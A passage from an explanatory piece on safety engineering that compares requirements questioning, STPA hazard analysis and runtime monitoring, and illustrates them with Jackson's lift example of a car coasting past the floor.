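| When it acts | Before coding, or during it | During design, and again after changes | In testing and operation |
| Flaws it can reach | Missing or unclear requirements that someone can explain | False beliefs and dangerous interactions that lead to a listed loss | Anything that surprises an observer, or breaks a monitored assumption |
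| What machines can do | Find gaps and write the questions | List the cases and draft scenarios | Compare measurements and keep records |
| What people must supply | The answers | The losses that matter, and knowledge of unusual circumstances | Expectations, and the assumptions to monitor |

The most automated part of each method also depends most on what somebody has already written. An agent can find a gap in a task description, a program can list every command in a control diagram, and a monitor can check a stated rule thousands of times a second. The fourth step of STPA can connect these methods because it produces a list of beliefs. Analysts can ask the people most likely to know whether those beliefs are true, and engineers can monitor the ones that may change.

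In Jackson's lift example, the assumption is that the car coasts 8 inches. The building's owner probably doesn't know whether that is true, but a maintenance engineer could measure it in a few minutes. That measurement would become outdated as the machinery wore. A sensor that recorded where the car stopped would show the distance increasing to 9 and then 10 inches, long before it reached 12. Engineers who had considered an overshoot during the design might also have made the doors stay shut whenever the car was not level with the floor, which would protect passengers even if nobody read the sensor's records.
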